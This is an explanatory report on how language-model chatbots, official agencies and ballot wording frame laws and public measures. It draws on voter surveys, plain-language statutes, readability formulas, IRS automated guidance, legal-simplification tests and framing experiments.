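# Who decides the framing when AI explains laws and public plans

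## What framing is and who now explains laws to the public

Most people know a law, a ballot measure or a road plan only through somebody else's explanation. Government agencies, newspapers and political parties used to write nearly all of these explanations. Language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) now write some of them too, usually through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. In this report, the *official text* is the law, bill, ballot measure or plan itself, and an *AI explanation* is a language model's summary, simplification or answer about it. Anyone who explains an official text briefly has to leave most of it out and choose how to word the rest. Those choices can favour one side of a public question even if every sentence is true.

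In 2026 Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whom she should vote for. Claude at first declined, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). Taylor, a liberal Democrat, then asked for well-regarded progressive groups and help voting strategically. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race and recommended the incumbent for mayor. The voters in that article all asked about candidates, but ballots can also include measures, and Californians had 14 propositions to research that autumn. For Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026), correspondent David Brancaccio tried three chatbots on his own California ballot.

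Suppose, then, that a voter photographs a county tax measure and asks what it does. The sales tax in this invented county is 8.5 percent. Half a percentage point of that expires at the end of the year, and the measure would continue it for ten years and spend the money on roads and buses. A chatbot could begin its answer with either of these sentences:

- The measure keeps the sales tax at its current rate of 8.5 percent.
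- The measure raises next year's sales tax from 8 percent to 8.5 percent.

Both are true, but one compares the measure with what shoppers pay today, and the other compares it with what they will pay if the measure fails. A voter who reads only one may well think differently of the measure than a neighbour who reads only the other.

### Framing and factual error

Picking one of those sentences frames the measure. Framing means selecting, ordering and wording information so that one reading stands out more. The best-known definition comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who in *Framing* (1993) listed four functions of a frame: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and recommending a remedy. A single frame may serve only one or two of them.

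Two explanations of the county tax could differ on every item in Entman's list without either containing a false sentence. One could start with potholes and late buses, trace them to years of tight budgets, treat safe streets as something a county owes its residents, and present the tax as the way to pay for them. The other could start with the cost of living, trace it partly to taxes on everyday purchases, include the objection that a sales tax takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, and leave the reader inclined to let the half point lapse.

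Factual error is a separate fault. "The measure raises the sales tax to 9 percent" is wrong, and anyone with the official text can show it. Nobody can refute the two sentences about 8.5 percent that way, because the official text and the current tax rate support both. Errors are therefore much easier to count, and they get much of the attention. For instance, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Omissions fall between error and framing. Experts warned in Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) that AI tools may leave out key information or context when people ask about elections. An answer about the county measure that leaves out the ten-year term contains no error, but a reader could conclude that the tax is permanent.

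Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing, as the political scientist James Druckman did in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (2001). *Equivalence framing* states the same fact in two logically equivalent ways. The textbook example is describing an operation as one that 90 percent of patients survive or one that 10 percent die from. The two tax sentences are also an example if the reader knows that half a point is about to expire, because each then follows from the other. *Emphasis framing* stresses some true considerations and leaves others in the background. "The measure pays for road repairs" and "the measure costs a family that spends $20,000 a year on taxable goods $100" can both be true, but neither follows from the other.

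An explanation's wording is easier to check than its emphasis. Two equivalent sentences carry the same information, so a tester can show each to a different group of readers and attribute any difference in their opinions to the wording. A cautious writer can simply print both. But a tax measure has many true consequences, and choosing which ones to include in a four-sentence answer requires a judgment about what matters to voters. Summaries are especially prone to framing by emphasis because their writers have to leave out most of the source.

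### How a language model comes to write an answer

The company that trains a model, its *developer*, starts with an enormous collection of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, the model readily produces phrasings that are common in the collection. The developer then has people compare alternative answers to the same question and trains the model towards the ones they prefer, so their taste in tone, length and balance influences its answers. Before a user types anything, the model also receives a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions from the developer or from the *deployer*, the government body, platform or company that offers the model to the public. If the question concerns something recent, such as a measure on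 next month's ballot, the chatbot usually runs a web search and adds text from some of the pages it finds. The model then uses the system prompt, the retrieved text, the photograph and the question to calculate how probable each possible next fragment is. It selects one, appends it, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

The description of the county's tax comes from many earlier decisions by people who had never heard of the measure, and from whatever pages the search turned up, so nobody has to decide how to describe the tax. Outsiders can inspect little of this process. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources.

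Outsiders can, however, influence the pages that chatbots retrieve. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have noticed and begun to publish more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. Campaigns for and against a ballot measure have the same incentive, because the side that puts more readable pages online may supply more of the words in a chatbot's answer.

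### Old explainers and new ones

Agencies publish guides to the laws they administer. Legislative analysts, the nonpartisan staff of a legislature, estimate what a proposal would cost and do. In California, their office writes the analysis of each state proposition in the official voter guide. Newspapers report and editorialise, and parties and campaigns send leaflets. The last explanation many voters see before deciding is the *ballot label*, the short official description of a measure on the ballot itself. All these explainers simplify and frame. The legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the word "simplexity" for official guidance that makes complicated law look simple without disclosing the simplification. But readers generally know who is providing an explanation, and they allow for bias in a party's leaflet.

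Election officials would like voters to keep coming to them. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, said in ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) that the people who administer elections are the most trusted source. But AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that only 13 percent of Americans have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what the federal government tells them about elections and politics, down from 22 percent in 2024. The poll covered federal information and Simon runs a state office, so his claim and the poll result can both be right.

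According to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), Americans now routinely ask AI platforms what they once would have asked a librarian, an election office or a search engine. General chatbots are the best-known of these new sources, but search engines now also place AI summaries above their results, and small companies have begun to build tools only for official texts. *Red Eye Launches AI Tool to Help Missouri Voters Understand Ballot Measures* (Kroesen, 2026) describes one that went online six days before the November 2026 election. It explains Missouri's five statewide measures beside their full text and makes no voting recommendations. Red Eye's wider service covers statutes, bills and regulations in more than 20 languages. Users can set the length and reading level of an answer, or create a profile so that answers fit their circumstances.

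Putting the full text next to the explanation is a safeguard for anyone who compares the two. But tailoring an answer to a user's circumstances is emphasis framing by design, because it emphasizes what a measure does to that user and plays down its effects on everybody else. A shop owner and a bus passenger could get different, accurate accounts of the same county tax. Every household that receives a printed voter guide gets the same text, and opponents of a measure can read it and complain, whereas hardly anyone sees the tailored answers their neighbours get.

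### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports the share of users as 49 percent, up from 33 percent in 2024, though the size of the rise is approximate because Pew changed its question. Roughly four in ten adults search for information with chatbots, and 13 percent get news from them. Six in ten read the AI summaries in search results, compared with the 44 percent who use ChatGPT. Many people who read the summaries presumably typed an ordinary search and never asked for an AI explanation.

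Political use is much smaller, and the estimates depend heavily on the question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of U.S. adults, or some 20 million people, told Pew in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Of this group, 76 percent wanted candidates' positions, 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard or read, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to the local news site Fingerlakes1.com in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). These percentages are based on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. Among adults under 50, 11 percent used chatbots this way, compared with 4 percent of older adults.

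Broader questions produce larger numbers. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 adults, 23 percent said they used chatbots to learn more about a current issue, while 56 percent never used them to inform themselves about politics. In a May poll of registered voters by Change Research, 15 percent thought they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 62 percent expected to use Google Search, which may show an AI summary. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reasonably concludes that far more voters will come across AI-written political information than will look for it. None of these figures measures how many people ask AI about a law or a ballot measure.

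Evidence from other countries is about news, the closest subject to official texts that surveys have covered. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose globally from 7 percent to 10 percent in a year, though Press Gazette (2026) noted that the British and American figures were not rising. Among people who use chatbots for news, 34 percent use them to summarise it and 30 percent to make it easier to understand.

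In a survey across 27 countries and territories, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19 percent from search engines. But only 9 percent of respondents use chatbots for news, so a little under half of those users say they usually open the source, and people tend to overstate how often they do this. The share who open the official text of a bill is probably lower still, because a bill is harder to read than a news story.

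### From official text to reader

An AI explanation is the work of several parties, each of whom controls a different part of the framing.

| Link | What someone chooses | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Official text | What the law, measure or plan provides, and in which terms | Legislators, planners or a measure's sponsors |
| Simplification | Which provisions to mention, and what to compare them with | Agency staff, analysts, journalists and campaigners |
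| Model | Which wording and emphasis come most readily | The developer, with its human raters |
| Instructions | Tone, length, preferred sources and topics to refuse | The developer and the deployer |
| Reader | What to ask, and whether to open the source | The person who asks |
| Review | What counts as misleading, and what happens then | Courts and neutral offices for official explanations; mostly the companies themselves for AI explanations |

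An answer does not always pass through every link. Red Eye says its answers draw on official documents, but a general chatbot that searches the web for the county measure may find the county's summary, a newspaper article and an opponent's website without retrieving the measure itself. Its answer would then be based only on other people's summaries. If the county's press office chose today's tax rate as the point of comparison, that choice can reach the voter without anyone at the AI company having thought about it.

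Readers may not realise how much their own questions influence the framing. Asking whether the measure is another tax increase proposes one frame, and asking whether it will fix the roads proposes another. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion by AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the tools tend to mirror users' biases, presenting candidates from the voter's own point of view. Batista made a similar point to NPR, saying that a chatbot may select material that pushes people further the way they already leaned, so that they become more confident without learning much. These are expert judgments about candidate research, and it is unclear how far they apply to explanations of laws. The tools can still save voters considerable time. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter, said that preparing to vote took him an hour with Claude, compared with perhaps 20 hours the time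 before. Velez asked what the realistic alternative was, since few voters will spend hours in a county clerk's office.

Official and AI explanations differ most in how they are reviewed. In California, a voter who thinks a ballot label is misleading can ask a court to change it before the ballots are printed. That procedure does not cover a chatbot's answer about the same measure. AI developers have made public commitments instead. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to monitor its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises accurate and balanced responses on political topics. In both cases, the company that trains the model also decides what counts as neutral or balanced.

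## What is lost when a law is put into plain language

Governments were rewriting rules in simpler words long before chatbots did, and some legislatures have made this a legal duty. *Plain language* is writing that its intended readers can find, understand and use the first time they read it. If a rule has six conditions and the leaflet explaining it has room for two, someone has to choose which two to include.

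### What plain-language rules require

The *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires U.S. federal agencies to write clearly in any document that people need to get a benefit or file taxes, that describes a benefit or service, or that explains how to comply with a federal requirement. This includes letters, forms, notices and instructions, on paper or online. The Act does not cover regulations, so an agency can leave a rule hard to read as long as the leaflet explaining it is clear. Each agency must put a senior official in charge, train its staff and publish a compliance report every year. Section 6 rules out judicial review and gives readers no right they could enforce. Congress has not amended the Act since it passed.

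The Plain Writing Act defines plain writing as writing that is "clear, concise, well-organized" and follows other best practices for the subject and audience. The definition does not mention accuracy. An agency could make a leaflet more concise by cutting an awkward exception, and a reader who lost money as a result could not sue under the Act.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a general plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1, in 2023. Writers who follow it should make sure that readers get what they need, and can easily find it, understand it and use it. Since readers need to know the exceptions that apply to them, a critic can at least cite the standard when a plain-language version leaves one out. ISO added a part on legal communication, ISO 24495-2, in 2025. Neither part binds an organisation that has not adopted it, unless a law or contract refers to it.

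Like the American law, the New Zealand Parliament's *Plain Language Act 2022* creates no right or duty that a court can enforce (section 14). According to the Public Service Commission's guidance, *Plain Language Act 2022*, the Act applies to documents that set out requirements, entitlements or educational information for the public, and every agency must appoint a plain language officer. The government now wants to repeal the Act. The explanatory note to the New Zealand Parliament's *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2025) describes compliance as an inefficient use of resources and argues that agencies can keep improving their writing without a statute. Parliament's 2026 page on the bill lists it at second reading. The Public Service Commission's *Repealing the Plain Language Act 2022* (2025) recounts that most members of the public who made submissions had supported the Act's intent, but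 that an official committee on legislative design had advised against the Act, partly because plain language is subjective and depends on context.

### What a readability score measures

A reading grade avoids the problem of subjectivity, because anyone can calculate it, and some American states have written one into their election law. In 2025 Arkansas limited ballot titles to an eighth-grade level, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *2026 ballot measures are written at a graduate-school reading level, report finds* (2026), and about half of the states have some law meant to make measures easier to read. The most common yardstick is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level. J. Peter Kincaid derived it from an older test for the U.S. Navy in 1975, as Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026) explains. The formula is:

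grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs. The income tax sentence "You may not deduct the cost of household help" has nine words and eleven syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × (11 ÷ 9) − 15.59, or 2.3. Deleting "not" reverses the sentence's meaning but leaves the grade at 2.3.

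The tax code contains an exception to this rule. A writer could include a rough version of it: "You may not deduct the cost of household help unless you are too ill to care for yourself and the help is part of a plan of care." That sentence scores at grade 8.8, above an eighth-grade limit. Splitting it after "household help" and starting the second sentence with "You may deduct it if" lowers the grade to 3.9. So a grade limit does not force writers to drop an exception, but dropping it takes less work and gives a better score. The political scientist Shauna Reilly, who uses readability formulas in her own research, has warned that none can measure how complex a passage's ideas are or whether the ideas come in a logical order.

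Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections, scores the reading level of every statewide ballot measure's title. The titles of the 164 measures on 2026 ballots average grade 17, the level of a first-year graduate student. Ballotpedia's *2025 statewide ballot measures written at the highest reading level* gave an average of 21 for the year before, the highest since its records began in 2017. But only nine states voted on measures in 2025, 30 in all, so the drop in 2026 may have little to do with better drafting. Ryan Byrne, who edits Ballotpedia's ballot coverage, said that a title's score depends more on the state than on the measure's subject or type. In 2026, state averages ranged from 10 in Kentucky, Massachusetts and Tennessee to 33 in Colorado, where a proposed right to hunt and fish scored 48.

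The readability formula can produce unrealistic results, such as 48 years of schooling, because it adds grades for sentence length without limit. Colorado's ballot titles average 86 words, Alvarez reported in *Colorado's ballot questions require a 33rd-grade reading level. Seriously* (2026), and a single sentence of 86 words gains 33.5 grades from its length alone. Splitting it into four equal sentences would remove 25 of those grades without changing any difficult words.

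Amendment 85, on Colorado's November 2026 ballot, proposed limiting future ballot questions to an eighth-grade reading level. Supporters said this would make ballots easier to understand. Critics replied that it could undermine transparency rules, such as a new state law requiring any tax-cut measure to list the government programmes that could lose funding. They were more suspicious because the conservative group behind the amendment, Advance Colorado, has repeatedly used ballot initiatives to pursue its policies. A careful drafter could keep the list of programmes by using short sentences. If the list were dropped, voters would read about the tax cut but not about the programmes that could lose funding, which is emphasis framing in favour of the cut.

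### One tax rule, simplified three ways

*Simplexity* (Blank and Osofsky, 2017), an article on tax guidance, introduced the word for explanations that make the law seem simple but leave it as complicated as it was. An agency can hide the complications by stating contested law as if it were settled, adding its own interpretation, or leaving out exceptions. The article points out that real simplicity would require reforming the law itself.

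A plain-language version of the tax rule on household help can go wrong in all these ways. Americans generally cannot deduct personal living costs, such as a cleaner's wages, from their taxable income. They can deduct medical costs above 7.5 percent of their income. Those costs include long-term care for a chronically ill person if a licensed practitioner has prescribed it in a plan of care. A woman with dementia, for example, might pay an aide to cook, clean and keep her safe.

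The statute covers personal care that helps with her disabilities, but it does not specify how much of an aide's housework counts. The congressional report that accompanied it mentions cooking and cleaning, so an accountant could argue for deducting the aide's whole wage. An auditor could answer that some of the work is ordinary housekeeping. A leaflet that presents either position as settled hides this disagreement from readers. Telling them that housework does not count favours the Treasury, because people who might have won the argument never make it, while telling them that it counts favours the family unless an auditor disagrees.

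The explanation comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Its Publication 502, a guide to medical expenses, tells readers to divide an attendant's pay between nursing and household work by the time spent on each. In its example, a visiting nurse earns $300 a week and spends a tenth of the time on chores such as dishes and laundry, so the patient can count $270 as a medical expense. Congress did not write this arithmetic into the medical deduction. The method is sensible and suits auditors, who can check a timesheet, and families organised enough to keep one. The publication covers long-term care separately, and a shorter explanation that kept only the arithmetic would mislead the woman with dementia, whose aide may be cooking and watching over her at the same time.

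Leaving out the exception does the most damage. Blank and Osofsky put a case like hers to the Interactive Tax Assistant, an IRS website that asks taxpayers questions and then gives an answer. The tax scholar Clint Wallace reports in *Democratizing to Protect Against Government “Slop”*, a review of their book *Automated Agencies*, that it classed household help as a non-deductible expense. The answer is right for the vast majority of taxpayers, who benefit from its brevity. The Treasury also benefits, because it collects tax that the woman does not owe. If her income is $60,000, the aide costs $40,000 and she has no other medical expenses, she gives up a $35,500 deduction that someone with the same illness and a good accountant would claim.

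### Emma, the Interactive Tax Assistant and the problem of reliance

From 2019 through 2023, Blank and Osofsky examined the automated legal guidance of every U.S. federal agency. In 2021 they expanded the work under the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) reports that agencies used automation extensively, though its sophistication and legal content varied. Blank and Osofsky focused on two well-developed tools, the Interactive Tax Assistant and Emma, a virtual assistant that answers typed questions for U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services.

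Both tools used software to interpret what a person entered and then picked from responses that staff had prepared. Officials could therefore have read every possible answer before the public did, which nobody can do for a language model. Still, the Interactive Tax Assistant gave incorrect answers about work clothes, medical expenses and charitable contributions because it oversimplified the rules and asked too few questions, according to *Issues with Automated Guidance* (2021) from the tax blog Procedurally Taxing.

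Such tools also encourage agencies to simplify more. Blank and Osofsky (2025) argue in another chapter, *Simplexity*, that people expect a shorter and more direct answer from an online assistant than from a printed publication. They may also trust it more. A publication is written for everybody and usually mentions exceptions next to the general rule. Users of the Interactive Tax Assistant first enter personal details and then get an answer phrased for them, so they may reasonably conclude that it takes those details into account. The chatbots that voters consult about ballot measures have the same effect, and they are checked much less beforehand.

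A taxpayer who trusts the answer has little legal protection. The tool carries a disclaimer that its answers are not the kind of written advice that can excuse a penalty. *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2021) points out that if informal guidance is too generous, the IRS can contradict it in an audit. If it is too strict, people who follow it pay too much, and in practice nobody corrects them. Errors in both directions favour taxpayers who can afford lawyers, because lawyers work from the statute and regulations, and their clients avoid penalties as long as their position meets a fairly low standard of reasonableness.

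In October 2021, the IRS announced that taxpayers who reasonably and in good faith rely on the frequently asked questions on its website can use that reliance as a defence against certain penalties, though they still owe the tax. Challenging the guidance is harder, because courts generally review only an agency's final actions, and an answer from an online assistant may not be one. Blank and Osofsky conclude that such answers may have no place in American administrative law.

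In June 2022 the Administrative Conference adopted Recommendation 2022-3, which drew on Blank and Osofsky's study. It advises agencies to be open about the limits of their answers where the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and to let users keep a record of the exchange. Agencies should also consider whether to excuse users from a penalty if they relied on an answer in good faith, and announce what they decide. No agency has to comply. In *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky go further and propose that automated guidance should bind the agency that gives it. They also want agencies to explain changes to their answers, publish the decision trees behind those answers and make human staff easier to reach.

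Some of these proposals would suit language models better than others. A chatbot can easily save a dated record of a conversation, which a taxpayer could show to an auditor. But a language model has no decision tree to publish. Wallace would prefer to give generative AI to trained IRS employees, who would use it to help callers. That would be expensive. Training one agent in the IRS's small-business division takes two to three years, according to a 2023 report by the Treasury's tax inspector general that Wallace cites.

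### The defence of plain language

The woman with dementia would hardly be better off if the IRS gave her the statute instead. People who cannot read a law have to pay someone to read it, take someone else's word for it, or ignore it. Reilly and Sean Richey examined 1,211 ballot measures from 1997 to 2007 and found that more voters skipped the ones with harder wording. Defenders of plain language can fairly answer Blank and Osofsky that legalese also favours people with lawyers, probably by more than a leaflet does.

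People can also question whether the law has to be so hard to read. *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) compared contracts with nine other kinds of English in a collection of about 10 million words. The contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs and centre-embedded clauses, which sit in the middle of other clauses. An example is "A deduction that a patient whom a nurse has certified as chronically ill claims is valid." Readers have to remember "deduction" until they reach "is valid". The same content is easier to read as two sentences: "A nurse must certify that the patient is chronically ill. The patient can then claim the deduction."

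The researchers then gave 184 people contract excerpts with and without these features. Readers understood and remembered less of the excerpts with the features, even when they had plenty of experience with such texts, and centre-embedding reduced recall more than the other features did. In a follow-up published in 2023, lawyers also understood and remembered legalese less well than simpler contracts with the same content, and they rated the two as equally enforceable.

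These experiments support rewriting a law's sentences but not removing its conditions, because the simpler excerpts were meant to keep the content of the originals. A rewritten tax rule would still have an exception for chronic illness, and a leaflet would still have to mention it. But clearer drafting would leave agencies with less to simplify and let more readers check an explanation against the official text. The Plain Writing Act does little to make laws clearer, since it exempts regulations and does not require Congress to write its statutes plainly.

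### Whether language models keep the legal meaning

A language model can turn legalese into short sentences in seconds, but it is harder to establish whether it keeps the conditions intact. The most detailed recent test comes from Université Laval in Quebec. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) argues that legal texts need a stricter standard of meaning than ordinary ones. People often use "automobile" and "vehicle" interchangeably, but under Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile, so swapping the words in an insurance policy could change what it covers. The researchers therefore ask how well a simplified text conveys the legal details and exceptions, and whether it misrepresents the law.

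In one study, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, simplified 297 passages from Quebec home and car insurance forms. Five law students scored the results from 1 to 10. A student first decided whether a simplification was accurate (7 to 10), seemed imprecise (2 to 6) or was plainly wrong (1), then subtracted a point from the top of that range for each error, such as an invented fact or an omission. A simplification that omitted the maximum amount of cover could still receive a 9 if the student considered it accurate overall.

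The students' scores matched only 26 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Three students gave many perfect tens, while the other two more often rejected a simplification outright. Beauchemin and colleagues regard this disagreement as a normal result of legal interpretation. That is plausible, but with so little agreement, the scores cannot establish how often GPT-4 Turbo preserved the meaning of these clauses.

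The team used the students' average scores to train JUDGEBERT, a small language model that grades simplifications automatically. Its grades had a correlation of 0.74 with the students' averages, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best existing measure, BERTScore, reached 0.46. BERTScore also scored 82 percent of the simplifications higher than the students did. Scores that are too high are more dangerous than scores that are too low, because a company that relied on them would publish bad simplifications believing they were good.

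A second version of JUDGEBERT reached a correlation of 0.97, but the researchers had added pairs of identical sentences, which should get full marks, and pairs of unrelated sentences, which should get none. Both kinds are easy to grade, and adding them also raised BERTScore's correlation to 0.94. Training on these pairs was still useful, because only the version of JUDGEBERT that did so could reliably recognise both kinds. For real simplifications, 0.74 is the better guide, and only for French insurance clauses, because the researchers did not test the model on other legal texts.

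Zimina-Poirot et al. (2025), in *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language*, worked from individual examples instead of scores. They found that tools such as ChatGPT can greatly simplify legal texts but do not account for legal implications and context, and they recommend that people check the results. Their observations are preliminary, and newer models may well account for both better.

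In the Quebec test, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor the students saw the rest of each insurance contract, so they could judge a clause only by its own wording. Better models would not remove this limitation, because the exceptions to a rule are often written elsewhere. In the U.S. tax code, for example, the ban on deducting personal expenses and the definition of long-term care are in different sections. A model could receive full marks for simplifying the ban and still leave the woman with dementia believing that she cannot deduct the cost of her aide.

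## How much wording changes what people choose

An explanation can keep every condition of a law and still influence readers through its wording. In the best-known study of this effect, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 Americans. One group of 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose Program A. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of them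 chose the first programme, although saving 200 of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further life or dollar counts for less than the one before. Suppose that saving *n* lives is worth the square root of *n*, and losing *n* lives is worth the same amount with a minus sign. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. For losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so people prefer the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses more weight than gains of the same size.

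The two sentences about the county sales tax also use different reference points. A yes vote seems to cost shoppers nothing if the measure "keeps" the current rate, but it looks like a loss if the measure "raises" next year's rate.

But a 50-point swing is a poor guide to how such a sentence would affect a real ballot, because the students were choosing between a certainty and a gamble with only the description to go on. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman ran a test much closer to civic texts in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, surveying 3,510 American adults in January 2020. Some read that 80 percent of Americans live close enough to a hospital for emergency care, others that 20 percent live too far away. The survey used similar pairs for school graduation, drinking water and plastic in fish. Across the four issues, the negative versions made people angrier, by an average of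 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and slightly raised the priority they gave the problems for government action, by 0.28 points.

Other respondents also read about a policy that would improve the situation for $10 billion a year. On the hospital issue, some read that it would raise the share of people close enough to a hospital from 80 to 90 percent, and others read that it would cut the share too far away from 20 to 10 percent. Support for the two versions was almost identical on all four issues. The researchers could hardly have missed a shift as large as Tversky and Kahneman's, but with only 412 to 450 people per issue, they could have missed one of two or three percentage points, which is enough to decide a close vote.

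People who respond to a frame may be responding rationally. Sahn and colleagues describe an "information leakage" explanation, in which speakers tend to use positive wording when things are going well, and listeners know it. For example, sports analysts talk about a good team's wins and a bad team's losses. Similarly, a voter who reads that a measure "keeps" a tax may infer that the writer considers it routine. That inference is reasonable when the writer is human, but less reliable when a language model has picked up the verb from a campaign website.

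Rewording seems to matter more when it makes the same difference look much bigger. Sahn and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people chose between two economic policies. When the policies were described as producing 90 and 95 percent employment, 46 percent of people chose the second. When the same policies were described as producing 10 and 5 percent unemployment, 64 percent did, presumably because halving unemployment sounds like a larger achievement.

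Ted Rossier found a similar gap in an online experiment with 502 adults, described in The Journalist's Resource's *Ballot measures* (2022). Sixty percent supported a tax increase for public education when the question called it "one cent per dollar", but only a third did when it was called "a 22 percent increase". Both descriptions are accurate if the existing tax is 4.5 cents per dollar, because an extra cent is then a rise of about 22 percent. Some participants may have misread the second version as a tax of 22 cents on the dollar, in which case the wording confused them rather than changing what they wanted. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot could describe the county's half cent as a 6 percent increase.

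### Titles and questions on the ballot

Hastings and Cann (2014), in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*, gave 828 people a ballot question on same-sex marriage with one of two titles, "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" or "Protect Marriage". *State ballot questions and the power of wording*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that about 39 percent voted yes under the first title and slightly more than 50 percent under the second. That difference would have changed the result of a vote, even though most people already had opinions on the subject.

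Few people switched sides, however. The title mainly affected whether people who already leaned towards yes voted yes or abstained. It had a pronounced effect on people without a college education and little or no effect on those with one. Both titles read like campaign slogans, so 12 points is probably close to the largest effect a title can have on this subject. A neutral-sounding explanation couldn't use wording that strong.

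In May 2021, Pennsylvania voters were deciding whether the legislature should be able to end a disaster emergency without the governor's approval. Republican officials considered the state's wording of the question biased. The Franklin & Marshall College Poll tested that wording against a version it wrote in everyday language, randomly assigning one or the other to each respondent. Yost reports in *Ballot Initiative Experiment* that 31 percent said yes to the official wording and 42 percent to the everyday one.

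The pollsters also gave some respondents a short briefing on emergency declarations. Support under the official wording was 25 percent without the briefing and 37 percent with it, while support under the everyday wording was 42 percent either way. The briefing therefore reduced the gap from 17 points to 5. Yost does not give the sample size, so it is hard to say how precise these figures are. The poll also cannot show that plainer language made the difference, because a pollster who rewrites a disputed question also makes new choices about what to emphasise.

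### Easier words and the yes vote

If plainer wording raises support, simplifying a measure can change votes even when the writer has no opinion about it. *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording* (Shulman, Sweitzer and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on real measures. The researchers asked 240 registered Ohio voters in a laboratory to vote on measures from other states as if they were in a voting booth. One group of 120 voted on 40 measures from 2012 and 2014, and the other group voted on 24 that were due to appear on ballots in 2018. Nobody had spent campaign money on any of these measures, so the participants were unlikely to have heard of them.

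The researchers scored each measure by how often its words appear in a large collection of English fiction. After voting, participants read the measures again and rated how easy they were to understand. They rated measures with more common words as easier, and the measures they rated easier got more support. Shulman and colleagues think people mistake the pleasant feeling of easy reading for a favourable opinion of the proposal. Difficult reading has the opposite effect, and may also convince people that they know too little to vote.

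The laboratory votes matched the real election results for 55 of the 64 measures, but a guess that every measure would pass would have been right for 49. A more serious problem is that the researchers did not reword any measures, so those with common words may also have proposed more popular things. In a pretest, voters found these measures more familiar, interesting and important. The analysis adjusts for those ratings, but not for everything else that could make a proposal popular, and the researchers call the causal effects "conjectural".

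Shulman and colleagues also repeated the analysis with Flesch reading ease and the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, neither of which measures how familiar the words are, and found no support for their hypotheses. A state could therefore lower its ballot titles to an eighth-grade level without producing the effect they describe. It could also produce the effect by replacing a few rare words, without changing the grade level.

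In experiments that do rewrite the text, the effect of simpler wording can depend on what people already think. Matthew Goldberg and Cheryl Carmichael, whose 2017 work Shulman and colleagues discuss, found that people without an opinion on a policy supported it more when the wording was simple. People who already favoured the policy also liked the simple version better, but opponents rated it lower than the complex one. Clear wording apparently helped people with an opinion recognise what they were voting on.

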